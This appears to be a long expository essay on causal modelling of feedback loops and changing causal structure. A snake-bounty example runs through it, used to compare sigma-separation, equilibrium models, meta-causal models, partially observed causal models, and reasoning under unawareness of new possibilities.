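The four chance terms are independent and normally distributed. The variables x₃ and x₄ cause each other, and every path from x₁ to x₂ runs through both. Given x₃ and x₄, x₁ still carries information about x₂, although d-separation implies that they are independent because conditioning on x₃ and x₄ blocks every path. Solving the equations gives x₃ = (e₃ + x₁e₄)/(1 − x₁x₂), and x₄ has the same denominator. When x₁x₂ is close to 1, x₃ and x₄ are usually very large. If both are moderate, x₁x₂ is probably not close to 1, which makes x₁ and x₂ dependent. Their joint density given x₃ and x₄ contains the factor |1 − x₁x₂|, which cannot be written as a function of x₁ times a function of x₂. In an acyclic model the corresponding factor always equals 1.

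Patrick Forré and Joris Mooij developed a replacement called σ-separation (sigma-separation). It groups variables into strongly connected components, the largest sets in which every variable directly or indirectly causes all the others. A known variable blocks a path only if the path includes an arrow from that variable to one outside its component. The arrow from x₃ to x₄ stays inside the loop, so knowing x₃ does not block the path, and the rule no longer implies that x₁ and x₂ are independent.

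Bongers and colleagues show that σ-separation is correct whenever each component's equations have exactly one solution given the variables outside the component. They prove this by replacing each component's equations with their solution, which produces an acyclic model with the same probabilities, to which d-separation applies.

The new rule is safer but yields fewer independences. B, K, F and W all belong to one component of the bounty graph. H is still independent of B given K and F, because the arrows from K and F to H lead out of the loop. But σ-separation never implies that two variables in the same loop are independent, so the official can learn little from it about which variables in the loop affect which. The older rule remains valid for linear cyclic models under mild conditions on the chance terms, and for some models with discrete variables. The bounty model fits neither case,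 because breeding starts only above 3 coins.

### Settings and responses

The economists Halbert White and Karim Chalak had extended Pearl's models to optimization, equilibrium and learning some years earlier. Pearl's definition required the equations to have a unique solution for all values of the background variables. White and Chalak argue in *Settable Systems* (2009) that this requirement excludes even simple cases of machine learning.

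In their main example, a program predicts a quantity Y from another quantity X with the formula α + βX, choosing α and β to minimize the expected squared error. Programmers sometimes hold one number fixed while the program optimizes the other. Suppose X always equals 2 and Y averages 10. For a given β the best α is 10 − 2β, and for a given α the best β is (10 − α)/2. Treated together as a cyclic model, these equations have infinitely many solutions, because every pair with α + 2β = 10 satisfies both. But each equation by itself still determines the best value of one number when the other is fixed. For example, if α is fixed at 4, the best β is 3.

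White and Chalak therefore distinguish between a variable's setting, which someone assigns from outside, and its response, which is the value it takes under a governing principle such as optimization. A partition specifies which variables respond together while the others stay at their settings. In the example, α can respond to a fixed β, β to a fixed α, or both can respond jointly. If several joint responses are equally good, the modeler adds a further criterion. White and Chalak choose the simplest prediction, here α = 10 and β = 0.

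This separation is useful for the bounty loop under the hunting ban, which has no joint solution. If the office sets the bounty at 5 coins, the contractors' response leads to 1,400 wild snakes. If a survey finds 1,400 wild snakes, the office responds with a bounty of 7 coins. Both answers are correct, and the official can use them without assuming that a joint solution exists. But to work out what happens when both sides respond at once, he needs either an equilibrium or the season-by-season calculation.

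The governing principle also helps decide what belongs in the model. In White and Chalak's approach, the decision problem determines which variables are responses and which come from outside the model, while Pearl leaves this choice to the researcher. For the contractors, the decision problem is how to earn the most from the bounty. An official who wrote that problem down would at least have a reason to ask what else earns them money, though the framework doesn't list their options.

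### A resting point the loop never reaches

Now suppose the office reacts more strongly and pays one coin for every 100 wild snakes. If the contractors only hunt, W = 1000 − W, and the only solution is 500 snakes at a bounty of 5 coins. But if the last survey found 800 snakes, the office pays 8 coins, the contractors kill 800, and 200 remain. The next bounty is 2 coins, which leaves 800 again. The count alternates between 800 and 200 indefinitely, and it stays at 500 only if it starts there.

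If the contractors breed snakes, the equation for a bounty above 3 coins is W = 400 + W, which has no solution, and the number of wild snakes rises by 400 every season. There is no solution for a bounty of 3 coins or less either.

| Office's rule | Contractors | Solution for W | W in the next four seasons, after a survey of 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B = W/200 | hunt only | 667 | 600, 700, 650, 675 |
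| B = W/200 | hunt and breed | 800 | 800, 800, 800, 800 |
| B = W/100 | hunt only | 500 | 200, 800, 200, 800 |
| B = W/100 | hunt and breed | none | 1,200, 1,600, 2,000, 2,400 |

A cyclic model distinguishes the last case from the others, because that is the only case where the equations have no solution. But it doesn't distinguish hunting under the weaker rule, where the loop settles, from hunting under the stronger rule, where the loop never settles.

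In *Feedback, condensation and induced confounding*, Desai, Parimi and Singh (2026) make this distinction for engineered systems. They place a loop in "Regime 2a" if it has a unique resting point, and in "Regime 2b" if it also returns there after a disturbance. For a linear system in which each new state equals a matrix times the old state plus an input, Regime 2a requires that the matrix not have 1 as an eigenvalue. Regime 2b requires the stronger condition that all its eigenvalues have magnitude less than 1.

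One of their counterexamples is a system whose multiplier is −1, as for hunting under the stronger rule. Desai and colleagues describe a digital thermostat with the same problem. If an engineer tunes it too aggressively, its valve starts to alternate from one reading to the next, although the room's equilibrium temperature doesn't change.

As the system approaches this boundary, its fluctuations grow long before the equilibrium shows any sign of danger. Suppose the weather adds or removes a random number of snakes each season, with a standard deviation of 10, and the contractors only hunt. Under the rule B = W/200, the wild population fluctuates around 667 with a standard deviation of about 12. With W/110 the figures are 524 and 24, and with W/101 they are 502 and 71. An official who looked only at the equilibrium would see fewer snakes each time the office strengthened its response, and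 might well strengthen it again. The danger is more visible when the contractors breed snakes, because the equilibrium then rises from 800 under W/200 to 4,400 under W/110.

In nonlinear systems, a loop can also settle reliably even though its equations have more than one solution. It may have two resting points, each of which attracts the system from nearby, and the system's history determines which one it reaches.

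An equilibrium model also requires a loop that runs fast enough to be treated as settled. Desai and colleagues derive how much faster than the surrounding process it must run. Under the rule B = W/200, the distance to the resting point halves every season, so the loop takes four seasons to cover about 94 percent of it. If the contractors find a new way to earn the bounty every second season, the loop will rarely be near the model's equilibrium. Equilibrium models therefore work better for optimizers that change their methods slowly.

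### Equilibria that depend on the starting amounts

A feedback loop can reliably settle at an equilibrium that depends on where it started. *Beyond Structural Causal Models* (Blom, Bongers and Mooij, 2018) examines this problem in a standard chemical reaction. An enzyme binds to a molecule called the substrate to form a complex. The complex either falls apart or turns the substrate into a product and releases the enzyme. New substrate flows in at a constant rate, and product flows out.

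Let S, E, C and P be the concentrations of substrate, free enzyme, complex and product. They change at these rates:

- S changes at the rate k₀ − k₁SE + k₋₁C
- E changes at the rate −k₁SE + (k₋₁ + k₂)C
- C changes at the rate k₁SE − (k₋₁ + k₂)C
- P changes at the rate k₂C − k₃P

The rates of change of E and C are equal and opposite, so E + C stays constant. Every enzyme molecule is either free or bound, and the reaction neither makes nor destroys any.

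Blom and colleagues simulate the reaction with k₀ = 0.4, k₋₁ = 0.3, k₁ = 1.0, k₂ = 1.1 and k₃ = 0.5. At equilibrium, the enzyme must convert substrate as fast as it arrives, so 1.1 × C = 0.4 and C is about 0.36. If the total amount of enzyme is 1, about 0.64 remains free and S settles at 0.80. If the total is 2, about 1.64 remains free and S settles at 0.31. If the total is below about 0.36, the enzyme can't convert substrate as fast as it arrives, and the substrate accumulates without limit.

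Blom and colleagues show that no structural causal model with these four variables can give the right value of S in each case. They do this by working out what its equations would have to be. If an experimenter holds E, C and P fixed, S settles at (k₀ + k₋₁C)/(k₁E), so a correct model must use that equation for S. The same reasoning determines the other three equations. None of the four equations contains the starting amounts, and the equations for E and C are two forms of the same relation. The resulting model has many solutions, including those with S = 0.80 and S = 0.31, and does not determine which one will occur.

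Adding the total amount of enzyme, T, as a fifth variable, with E = T − C, repairs the model only as long as nobody interferes with C. An experimenter who holds C fixed has to add or remove complex, which changes the total, so E no longer equals T − C. The correct equation for E therefore depends on which other variables the experimenter holds fixed, which a structural causal model doesn't allow.

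Blom and colleagues propose causal constraints models instead. Such a model is a list of relations between variables, each with the interventions under which it holds. An ordinary structural equation holds unless someone intervenes on the variable on its left, so any structural causal model with real-valued variables can be written this way. A causal constraints model can also include E + C = T, which holds unless someone intervenes on E or C. Another relation says that S − E keeps its starting value, and it holds only when someone fixes C and leaves S and E alone. With these two relations and the four from the rates, the model gives the correct resting point under every hard intervention that lets the system settle, and has no solution when the system does not settle.

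The same approach corrects a textbook model of predators and prey. Its equations have a resting point at which both species survive, but the two populations circle that point forever unless they start there. A structural causal model gives the resting point as its solution. Blom and colleagues add a quantity that stays constant along each cycle, and the constraints then correctly have no solution unless the populations start at the resting point. Causal constraints can also express relations that hold under all interventions, such as the gas law.

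Blom and colleagues prove that a causal constraints model exists for any system of differential equations with a unique solution from each starting point. The proof is of limited practical help because it builds the model by recording the outcome for every possible set of intervention targets. They also acknowledge that these models do not yet have an intuitive graph. The modeler must also know in advance which interventions break which relations. If a cell starts to produce more enzyme, E + C rises even though nobody has fixed either variable, and the model does not show that the relation has stopped holding.

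The enzyme case is also narrower than the theorem may suggest, because an ordinary structural causal model fails there only if someone can intervene on C. Blom and colleagues note that if nobody does, such a model of the other three concentrations describes the equilibrium completely.

### Intervening before or after the system settles

A model of a system at equilibrium can mispredict the effect of an intervention even when the equilibrium exists, is unique and is always reached. *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations* (Blom, van Diepen and Mooij, 2020) discusses a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open. The water's depth determines the pressure at the drain, and the pressure and the size of the drain determine the outflow. The water rises or falls until the outflow equals the inflow.

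At rest, the variables determine one another in a different order. The inflow fixes the outflow, because the two must be equal. The outflow and the size of the drain fix the pressure, and the pressure fixes the depth. Blom and colleagues obtain this order with an algorithm that Herbert Simon published in 1953. The order gives correct predictions for many changes. On the Moon, for example, where gravity is about one sixth as strong, the water would settle about six times as deep, with the same pressure and outflow as on Earth.

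Suppose someone holds the water at twice its resting depth by adding more whenever it falls. Depth comes last in the equilibrium order, so a modeler who replaces only the equation for depth will predict no change in the outflow. In fact, the pressure and outflow both double. Blom and colleagues conclude that for systems like this one, a single graph of variables may not show both the independences in the data and the effects of interventions. They recommend graphs that also contain nodes for the equations, so that a modeler has to state which equation an intervention replaces.

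The computer scientist Denver Dash had identified the general problem in 2005, in *Restructuring Dynamic Causal Systems in Equilibrium*. A modeler can intervene on a dynamic model and then let it settle, or let it settle first and then intervene on the resulting equilibrium model. Dash found that the two procedures do not always give the same answer, and argued that the modeler should intervene first.

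A small change to the office's rule produces the same effect. Suppose the office wants 750 wild snakes, and each season it raises the bounty by one coin for every 200 snakes above that target, or lowers it at the same rate when there are fewer. If the contractors only hunt, the loop settles at 750 snakes and a bounty of 2.5 coins. At equilibrium, the target determines W, W determines the number of kills, and the kills determine the bounty. The bounty comes last in this order, so it seems to affect nothing. But if the office froze the bounty at 2 coins, there would be 800 wild snakes, not the 750 an official would expect from the equilibrium order, because freezing the bounty switches off the rule that was holding W at the target.

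Desai and colleagues find the same pattern in controllers that keep adjusting until an error disappears. Under certain conditions, the controller's internal state comes last in the equilibrium order, and the strength of its response does not affect where the measured system settles. If the office adjusted the bounty by one coin for every 300 snakes instead of 200, the count would still settle at 750, but more slowly.

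The philosopher Naftali Weinberger replies to this kind of criticism in *Intervening and Letting Go*. He argues that some systems have two incompatible causal models, one for when people hold a certain variable fixed and one for when they let it vary. The second model makes false predictions about what happens when someone fixes that variable, but Weinberger sees no general reason to prefer the first. For the bounty with a target, the equilibrium model incorrectly predicts what happens if the office freezes the bounty, but it correctly predicts the effect of changing the target. If the office raises the target to 800, the count settles at 800 and the bounty at 2 coins.

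Weinberger's defense is convincing for an official who knows which variables people will hold fixed. But because of the contractors, he may no longer know this. If they release enough snakes before each survey to keep the count at 1,000, they hold W fixed, and the count stays 250 above the target. The office then raises the bounty by 1.25 coins every season until its money runs out, while the equilibrium model still predicts 750 snakes and 2.5 coins.

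## Third view: the graph itself should be a variable in the model

Supporters of the third view want the model to include the conditions that create and remove arrows. The official could draw one graph for a district without farms and another for a district with them, and each would be correct for the seasons in which it applied. But when he raised the bounty, he had no rule for when the second graph replaces the first.

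### Interventions that alter structure

*Comparative process tracing* (Russo, 2009), a review of the philosopher Daniel Steel's book *Across the Boundaries*, connects Steel's view of policy to the Lucas critique. As Russo reads him, Steel thinks policies are a special kind of intervention, which he calls structure-altering because they change the causal mechanism itself, and he doesn't take the critique to show that economic methods are unreliable.

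In a master's thesis on economic policy, den Ottolander contrasts these with ideal interventions, which change one part of a mechanism and leave the others alone. Relative to the official's original three equations, raising the bounty from 2 coins to 3 is an ideal intervention, but raising it from 3 to 5 is not.

Calling an intervention structure-altering doesn't by itself help the official forecast its effects. Steel, who defined the term in 2006, was interested in how explanations of social systems at different levels relate, and he gave no procedure for predicting what such an intervention would do.

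Social scientists often explain outcomes by large features of a system, such as patriarchy or healthcare infrastructure, which are not values of any single variable. Some philosophers of science treat such a feature as a setting of the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how strongly one variable affects another. To find out what would happen without the feature, a researcher changes those numbers and solves the model's equations again.

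This forces people to be precise about what they are asking. The parameters in F = 400(B − 3) are 400 and 3. Suppose a councillor asks what would happen if breeding were half as attractive. At a bounty of 5 coins, halving the 400 reduces the number of snakes bred from 800 to 400, and so does raising the 3 to 4. Either change leads to 700 wild snakes at that bounty. But at 6 coins, the first leads to 700 and the second to 800, so the official can't answer until the councillor says which number would change.

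A researcher can also add a variable for the policy that changes the parameters. This works like the first view's switches, and the researcher still needs to know which parameters the policy would change.

### A machine whose states are graphs

Willig, Tobiasch and colleagues (2024), in *Systems with Switching Causal Relations*, model the changes between graphs directly. They call the result a meta-causal model.

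The modeler starts with an underlying process, which consists of all the possible states of the environment and a rule that gives the next state from the current one. In the snake district, a state might include every snake, every contractor's plans and the current bounty. The rule covers the behavior of both people and snakes. The modeler then chooses variables of interest, such as B, F and W, and specifies how to read their values from the state.

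The next part of the model is a function that assigns a type to each ordered pair of variables. The type describes how the first variable affects the second in the current state. The simplest choice has two types, "arrow" and "no arrow", but a modeler can also distinguish positive effects from negative ones. The only requirement is that one type means "no arrow".

Willig and colleagues arrange these types in a square matrix, with one row and one column for each variable, which they call a meta-causal state. It shows which arrows are currently active and what kind of effect each one has.

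Finally, a finite-state machine moves between a limited number of matrices. Each matrix is one condition of the machine, and the next matrix depends on the current one and the latest input, which is the state of the environment.

In the bounty example, the type for the pair (B, F) is "none" while the bounty is below 3 coins, because small changes in the bounty don't affect the number of snakes bred. When B passes 3, the type becomes "positive" and the arrow from B to F appears. The other entries stay the same, so the machine needs only two matrices.

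Whether an arrow appears depends partly on the test for arrows. Under Halpern and colleagues' test, the arrow from B to F exists at 2 coins too, whereas the function in the bounty example tests only small changes around the current state. Willig and colleagues deliberately place no restrictions on this function, so two modelers can disagree about when an arrow appeared even if they agree on all the facts about the snakes.

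The types are more informative when the list of variables is short. If the official lists only B and W, an arrow connects them at every bounty, but its type is negative below 3 coins and positive above 3. An ordinary graph of the two variables would look the same throughout.

Willig and colleagues use the game of tag to make a similar point. Each player's position depends on the other's, so both arrows are always present. When the chaser tags the other player, the two swap roles and the arrows swap types. An observer can tell who is chasing by seeing which player is heading towards the other.

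### When history matters

The machine adds little to the current bounty example, because the current bounty determines which matrix applies. It becomes more useful when the system's history matters. Suppose each bred snake initially costs 1.5 coins, of which 0.5 pays for a pen that lasts for years. The contractors sell their pens if they stop breeding. Without pens, they start breeding when the bounty rises above 3 coins, as before. Once they own pens, each snake they can house costs half a coin less, and the rule becomes F = 400(B − 2).

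| Last season | Bounty of 2 or less | Bounty above 2, up to 3 | Bounty above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arrow from B to F | no arrow | no arrow | arrow |
| Arrow from B to F | no arrow | arrow | arrow |

If the office pays 2.5 coins from the start, the contractors never build pens, and the season ends with 250 heads and 750 wild snakes. If the office first pays 5 coins for a season and then cuts the bounty to 2.5, the contractors breed 200 snakes in the pens they already own, and the season ends with 350 heads and 850 wild snakes. A context variable that records only the current bounty has the same value in both cases. The machine can represent the difference because its next matrix depends on the previous one.

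This would matter to an office that wanted to undo its mistake. Lowering the bounty to 3 coins would no longer close the farms.

### What causes an arrow

Willig and colleagues also use their models to identify what is responsible for an arrow. In their main example, agent A follows agent B. A's position depends on B's, so the ordinary graph has an arrow from B's position to A's, and tracing the causes of A's position back through the graph leads to B.

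But the arrow exists only because A's policy is to follow B. If A's policy were to stand still, the arrow would disappear. Willig and colleagues write this as A's policy → (B's position → A's position), where one arrow points at another. At this level, the root cause of A's position is A's policy. They consider both answers valid.

By the same reasoning, the official could change something other than the bounty. In the ordinary graph, the 5-coin bounty causes the extra snakes. But the arrow from the bounty to breeding exists because the contractors do whatever earns them the most. If the office instead employed hunters on a fixed wage, those hunters would have no reason to breed snakes, whatever the office paid per head elsewhere.

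A standard model could also reveal this if it had a variable for A's policy, because changing the policy changes A's position. Willig and colleagues accept that, but argue that comparing outcomes fails when several things prevent the same effect. Suppose two locks keep a door shut. Opening either lock alone leaves the door shut, so comparing outcomes gives each lock an effect of zero. In a meta-causal model, opening the first lock already removes one of the mechanisms that hold the door shut.

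The snake office could face the same situation. Suppose it pays 5 coins, the clerk refuses farm heads and the police close any farm they find. If the office announces that it is dropping one of these rules, there are still 500 wild snakes, because the other rule is enough to prevent breeding. An official who looked only at the count might conclude that the dropped rule was useless and drop the other one too. A standard model can also show the danger, but only if he thinks to check what happens when both rules are dropped.

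### Recovering mechanisms from unlabeled data

To build such a machine from data, the official would have to work out which seasons belong to which matrix. Willig and colleagues tested a simple version of this task. They generated data for two variables, X and Y, connected by one to four mechanisms. Each mechanism was a straight line with random noise, and some ran from X to Y and others from Y to X. The algorithm had to work out how many mechanisms there were from data that didn't show which one had produced each point.

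The algorithm guesses some lines, assigns each point to the line that fits it best, refits the lines, and repeats. It then checks whether the remaining errors have the shape expected of the noise. If they do, it reports the number of lines as the number of mechanisms. If no number from one to four passes the check, it gives no answer.

A random first guess is often poor. The safest start has two points from each line, and with four equally common mechanisms the chance of this is 4!/4⁸, or about 0.04 percent. At that rate, the algorithm would need 8,179 restarts to have a 95 percent chance of at least one such start. In practice it often recovered from worse starts, and Willig and colleagues estimated that 173 restarts would be enough.

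They ran the algorithm on 100 datasets for each number of mechanisms. When all the mechanisms were equally common, the results were:

| True number of mechanisms | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 17 | 2 |
| 2 | 54 | 5 | 41 |
| 3 | 22 | 10 | 68 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 92 |

The algorithm was usually right when it gave an answer, but it gave none for just over half of the datasets. When some mechanisms were up to 20 percent more or less common than average, the number of correct answers fell from 164 to 150.

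These conditions were favorable because there were only two variables, every mechanism was linear, and the algorithm knew the shape of the noise. In a larger graph, a researcher would have to find each variable's parents, the equations, and the matrix behind each data point all at once. Willig and colleagues say the problem becomes easy if any one of these is known, but they do not have a workable method for the general case.

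A method like this can also find only mechanisms that have already produced data, so even a perfect algorithm would have found no sign of breeding in the seasons at 3 coins or less.

### Arrows with mechanisms of their own

Chance may also affect whether an arrow forms. *Partially Observed Structural Causal Models* (Orujlu, Matelsky and colleagues, 2026) gives each possible arrow its own variable, which is 1 if the arrow is present and 0 if it is absent. Like any other variable, it has a mechanism, and people can intervene on its causes.

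Their main example is the retina, where a cell's type influences both which cells it connects to and how it responds to them. They call such background facts contexts. The modeler puts the variables in a fixed order. For each variable in turn, the model uses the contexts of earlier variables to generate the incoming arrows, then uses the contexts of the variable's actual parents to generate its own context. After generating all the arrows and contexts, the model gives each variable an equation that uses only its actual parents, then computes the values.

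In the snake district, the context of B could be the bounty that the office announces before the season. Chance could determine whether any local contractor knows how to rear snakes. Suppose farms form in 70 percent of the districts that announce 5 coins. The districts with farms end the season with 900 wild snakes, and the others end with 500. The average is 780, so an official who fitted a single equation to all the districts would make a wrong forecast for every one.

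The model distinguishes interventions on contexts from interventions on values. Changing a context can change which arrows form, while changing a value leaves the arrows and equations unchanged. If the office announces a bounty of 5 coins before the season, contractors may start farms. If it announces 2 coins and then raises the bounty to 5 without warning during the season, the contractors hunt more but have no farms, and 500 wild snakes remain at the end. Mechanised graphs make a similar distinction between interventions before and after people choose their decision rules.

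The arrow from B to F can't depend on the bounty's value in the same round, because the model generates all the arrows before any values. Orujlu and colleagues suggest putting earlier values into the context or using time steps, so that this season's bounty affects next season's arrows. With time steps, the first season at 5 coins would match the official's original forecast of 500 heads and 500 wild snakes. The farms would appear in the second season, after the office had declared the policy a success.

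### Acting on a single arrow

Orujlu and colleagues also allow interventions on one arrow at a time, which change how one variable affects another without changing the first variable's other effects. Suppose the clerk can recognize farmed heads, and the office announces that it will pay 5 coins for wild heads and 3 for farmed ones. The contractors then hunt as they would at 5 coins and breed as they would at 3, which leaves 500 wild snakes and no farms. If the office had cut the bounty for all heads to 3 coins, there would be 700 wild snakes.

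Such interventions can also distinguish models that otherwise look the same. Orujlu and colleagues compare two programs, x(y + z) and xy + xz, which give the same output for every input. If x is 2 and y and z are both 1, each program gives 4. If x is then changed to 3 in only one multiplication, the outputs differ. The first program, which has only one multiplication, gives 3 × 2 = 6, while the second gives 3 + 2 = 5.

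They prove a related result, that if nobody can observe the arrows in a causal model, interventions on values are not enough to predict the effects of interventions on arrows. This is because a few strong connections can have the same total effect as many weak ones. For example, at a bounty of 5 coins, 800 bred snakes might come from ten farms with 80 snakes each or five farms with 160 each, and there are 900 wild snakes either way. If the police then limit every farm to 100 snakes, the ten small farms are unaffected, but the five large ones produce only 500 snakes in total, and the number of wild snakes falls to 750.

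Orujlu and colleagues illustrated this with a detailed computer simulation of the human retina. In one version, they blocked 40 percent of the connections between two layers of cells and strengthened the rest to compensate. They then measured how much the cells' responses differed from those in the original version. The average difference was 0.044 when they fixed the voltage of a single light-sensitive cell and 0.131, about three times as large, when they set every working connection to the same strength. They used only two simulated patches of retina and reported no significance test for this comparison, so the proof is stronger evidence than the simulation.

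Another result is that if the contexts are hidden and nobody can intervene on them, data on the values cannot determine the rule that creates the arrows, even with interventions on values and on individual arrows. A researcher who can intervene on contexts and observe contexts, arrows and values can recover the rule, but only for the range of contexts that the interventions reach.

### Is a variable graph only a larger fixed graph?

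A defender of the first view will object that an arrow variable is just a switch. The official could write F = S × 400(B − 3) for bounties above 3, let the announced bounty and chance determine S, and get the same forecasts from a fixed graph.

For partially observed models, this objection is correct. Orujlu and colleagues say that their model reduces to a standard structural causal model only if the arrows and equations do not vary. That condition applies to a model of the original variables alone. They also draw an expanded graph, with extra nodes for the contexts and arrows, that is fixed and acyclic.

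They also note that their approach adds nothing beyond a context variable when the contexts are observed and fully determine the arrows. The model then amounts to a labeled graph, an older kind of model in which labels mark when each arrow is inactive. Their approach goes further when arrows form by chance, when contexts are hidden, or when people intervene on the process that forms the arrows. A fixed graph with enough switches and chance terms can represent these cases too. The practical advantage of their approach is that a researcher can describe just once how arrows form and combine data from many districts, instead of fitting a separate model to each graph.

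Willig and colleagues prove that a meta-causal model reduces to a standard one if the machine never leaves the matrix it starts in. An outside variable can then select the matrix, and the equations of the standard model depend on this variable. An office would meet this condition if it chose one bounty and kept it forever, but not if it moved the bounty back and forth across 3 coins.

The condition is sufficient, but Willig and colleagues do not show that it is necessary, and they hope to find a more general one. The reduction can work without the condition, as the example of the pens illustrates. The official can add a variable for the pens, give every variable one copy per season, and let last season's pens and this season's bounty determine F. This fixed graph also predicts 850 wild snakes when the bounty falls from 5 coins to 2.5. More generally, a modeler can add a node at each time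 step that records the current matrix and selects the equations.

To do so, the modeler needs the equations that go with each matrix, which the types don't specify. A "positive" effect of B on F might mean 200 extra snakes per coin or 400. Willig and colleagues see this as the main obstacle to a general reduction, because setting the outside variable might then produce a model that doesn't match the underlying process. They also describe a person whose stress feeds on itself, an example in which several matrices arise from the same equations.

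Given the equations, a large enough fixed graph with a memory can make the same forecasts as a variable one. The third view adds a more compact description and gives the official a reason to ask what would make an arrow appear.

### The number of graphs and the list of variables

Without further restrictions, the number of possible graphs grows quickly with the number of variables. Five labeled variables, as in the bounty model, allow 29,281 acyclic graphs, and six allow 3,781,503. A machine that could move from any of the five-variable graphs to any other would need rules for more than 850 million possible changes. If each of the 20 possible arrows can be positive, negative or absent, and loops are allowed, there are about 3.5 billion possible matrices.

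Most of these graphs will never occur, and the bounty example needs only two. But the official has to know about breeding to pick the right two. The fixed order that Orujlu and colleagues require reduces the number of graphs on five variables to 1,024, but it also rules out some changes. If B comes first in the order, no arrow from W to B can form within a season, so the model needs time steps to represent the office responding to a survey.

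Both approaches also start from a complete list of variables. The matrix in a meta-causal model has a fixed number of rows, and a partially observed model has a fixed number of nodes. New arrows can form between the listed variables, but neither model can add F if the official left it out.

An official who has never thought of farms can still get some use from a variable graph. He can list B, K, H and W and allow that direct arrows from B to H and W may form later, without knowing what would produce them. If they do form, and he learns their equations from the bad seasons, he has the same model he would have got by adding those arrows to his original graph. He still can't use it to predict what closing the farms would do.

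## Fourth view: no list of variables made in advance is complete

The first three views all require someone to list the variables in advance, and people who hold the fourth view think no such list is complete. The contractors look for any cheap way to produce heads, and that way may depend on variables the official didn't list.

Adding F after the bad season fixes the model only for that season, because the contractors can keep coming up with new ideas. A more capable optimizer makes the problem worse because it considers more ideas. The official may have thought of all the contractors' ideas if they consider ten, but this is less likely if they consider ten thousand.

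### Low probability and unawareness

An official who thinks breeding very unlikely is in a much better position than one who has never thought of it. Suppose the survey of wild snakes has a random error with a standard deviation of 50, and the official gives the model with farms a one-in-a-million chance. At 5 coins, his main model predicts 500 wild snakes and the survey finds 900, eight standard deviations higher. The model with farms predicts exactly 900. If the errors follow a normal distribution, this count is about 79 trillion times as likely with farms as without them. The odds in favor of farms therefore rise from one in a million to about 79 million to one in a single season.

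Bayes' rule multiplies each model's prior probability by the probability of the observation under that model, then divides by the total over all models. A model with a prior of zero keeps a probability of zero, and a model missing from the list doesn't enter the calculation. An official who has never thought of farms would remain certain of his hunting model and conclude that the surveyors had made an enormous mistake. If the survey had no error, the count would have a probability of zero under his model, and applying the rule would mean dividing zero by zero.

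Being unaware of a possibility also differs from giving it a probability of zero. Suppose a visitor asks, without offering any evidence, whether the contractors might breed snakes. An official who has already ruled this out has no reason to change his mind, but one who has never considered it may decide that it is quite likely.

In *Unforeseen Evidence*, Piermont (2019) gives the example of a patient who believes he has disease A, B or C. The patient learns from his doctor that C comes in two variants, C1 and C2, and that he has A, B or C1. He didn't know that C had variants, so he never gave that possibility a probability and cannot update on it in the usual way. Piermont proposes a rule, "extended Bayesianism", that lets the new beliefs cover possibilities the old ones could not express.

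### Learning of a new possibility

The best-known rule for such cases is "reverse Bayesianism", which the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013. As *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) explains it, discovering something new should leave the relative likelihoods of the known possibilities unchanged. Suppose the official gives a 75 percent chance that each coin brings 100 kills and a 25 percent chance that it brings 80. A friend then tells him about snake farms, and he gives them a 20 percent chance. The rule doesn't determine that figure, but once he has chosen it, the two older possibilities should get 60 and 20 percent, which keeps their ratio at three to one.

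The official also needs someone to tell him about the farms. The program in *Reasoning about Unforeseen Possibilities During Policy Learning* (2018) adds variables to its decision network (a causal graph with nodes for actions and rewards) while it learns to act. It can hold a dialogue with an expert who already knows every variable. It can't observe the past values of a variable it has just discovered, just as an official who learns of farms in the fifth season has no farm records for the first four. The method assumes that the program's first list is incomplete rather than wrong, so it adds variables but never removes any.

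The contractors in the snake district are the experts on breeding. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (Francetich and Schipper, 2025) studies a buyer who is unaware of some of a supplier's possible costs. Before she offers a choice of contracts, the supplier can point out possibilities she has missed. If she has overlooked only high costs, every supplier with such costs tells her, because her contracts would otherwise be useless to them. But no supplier tells her if she has overlooked only low costs, because she would use the information to offer worse terms. Contractors who can produce heads cheaply by breeding have a similar reason to keep quiet, so the official can't rely on them to complete his list.

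He might try to avoid the problem by starting with every possible model, which the theoretical agent AIXI comes close to doing. Its prior covers all environments that are "lower semicomputable", which roughly means that a program can approximate their probabilities ever more closely from below. A district with snake farms would be among them. But no computer can run AIXI, and even its prior is incomplete. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that an environment containing another AIXI agent is not lower semicomputable. Such an environment lies outside the prior, so guarantees that assume the prior includes the true environment don't apply.

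A more ordinary difficulty is that real reasoners are smaller than the world they live in. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of the problems facing agents that are part of their environment, says such an agent may have no way to start with a prior that contains every possibility. It must be able to think of new possibilities later.

### Beliefs over causal models

Halpern and colleagues describe how an agent might move from a refuted causal model to another. The agent assigns a probability to each causal model in a finite set, takes the action that seems best, and observes some of the results. It then discards every model under which those results were impossible and updates the probabilities of the rest by Bayes' rule. This works unless the agent has discarded every model it believed possible.

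For that case they use a conditional probability system, which has a separate probability distribution for every non-empty set of models. Each distribution describes what the agent would believe if it learned that the true model was in that set. The distributions must be consistent with each other, so if F″ is part of F′ and F′ is part of F, the probability of F″ given F must equal the probability of F″ given F′ times the probability of F′ given F.

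The official begins the season at 5 coins certain of his original equations, which predict W = 500. He sees W = 900, so he has to give them up and turn to the distribution for the models that predict 900 heads and 900 wild snakes. These include the three repairs described earlier: altered mechanisms alone, new arrows from B, and the new variable F. Suppose the distribution gives them 50, 20 and 30 percent. If a hunting ban later rules out the altered mechanisms, the other two must have 40 and 60 percent.

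The official doesn't have these figures in mind before the season. Halpern and colleagues treat them as the analyst's description of how the agent will react, because the agent does not expect to be surprised. In their version of the cobra story, they assume that the governor adopts the true model once his own has failed. He then withdraws the bounty.

Their account therefore describes the change of mind without explaining how anyone comes to think of breeding. The governor may be unaware of breeding, but the analyst listed it from the start. The analyst's list of variables is finite, all the possible models use only those variables, and the true model never changes. If the contractors found a route that neither the governor nor the analyst had thought of, the conditional probability system would have no distribution that included it.

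Some ways of revising beliefs would miss the farms even though the analyst has listed them. In one special case that Halpern and colleagues mention, the agent keeps a single graph, adjusts its equations, and looks for another graph only when it cannot explain the data with the first. The official would never replace his original graph, because the adjusted equations already fit the results without any new arrows.

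### False models that survive

A false model can also survive because the agent never does anything that would test it. Halpern and colleagues define a steady state as a set of beliefs and an action, where the action is the best one given the beliefs and its actual results leave the beliefs unchanged. In their example, an imagined tribe prays every morning because it believes that the sun would not rise otherwise. The sun rises every day, as the tribe expects. Skipping the prayer once would refute the belief, but the tribe thinks that is too dangerous to try.

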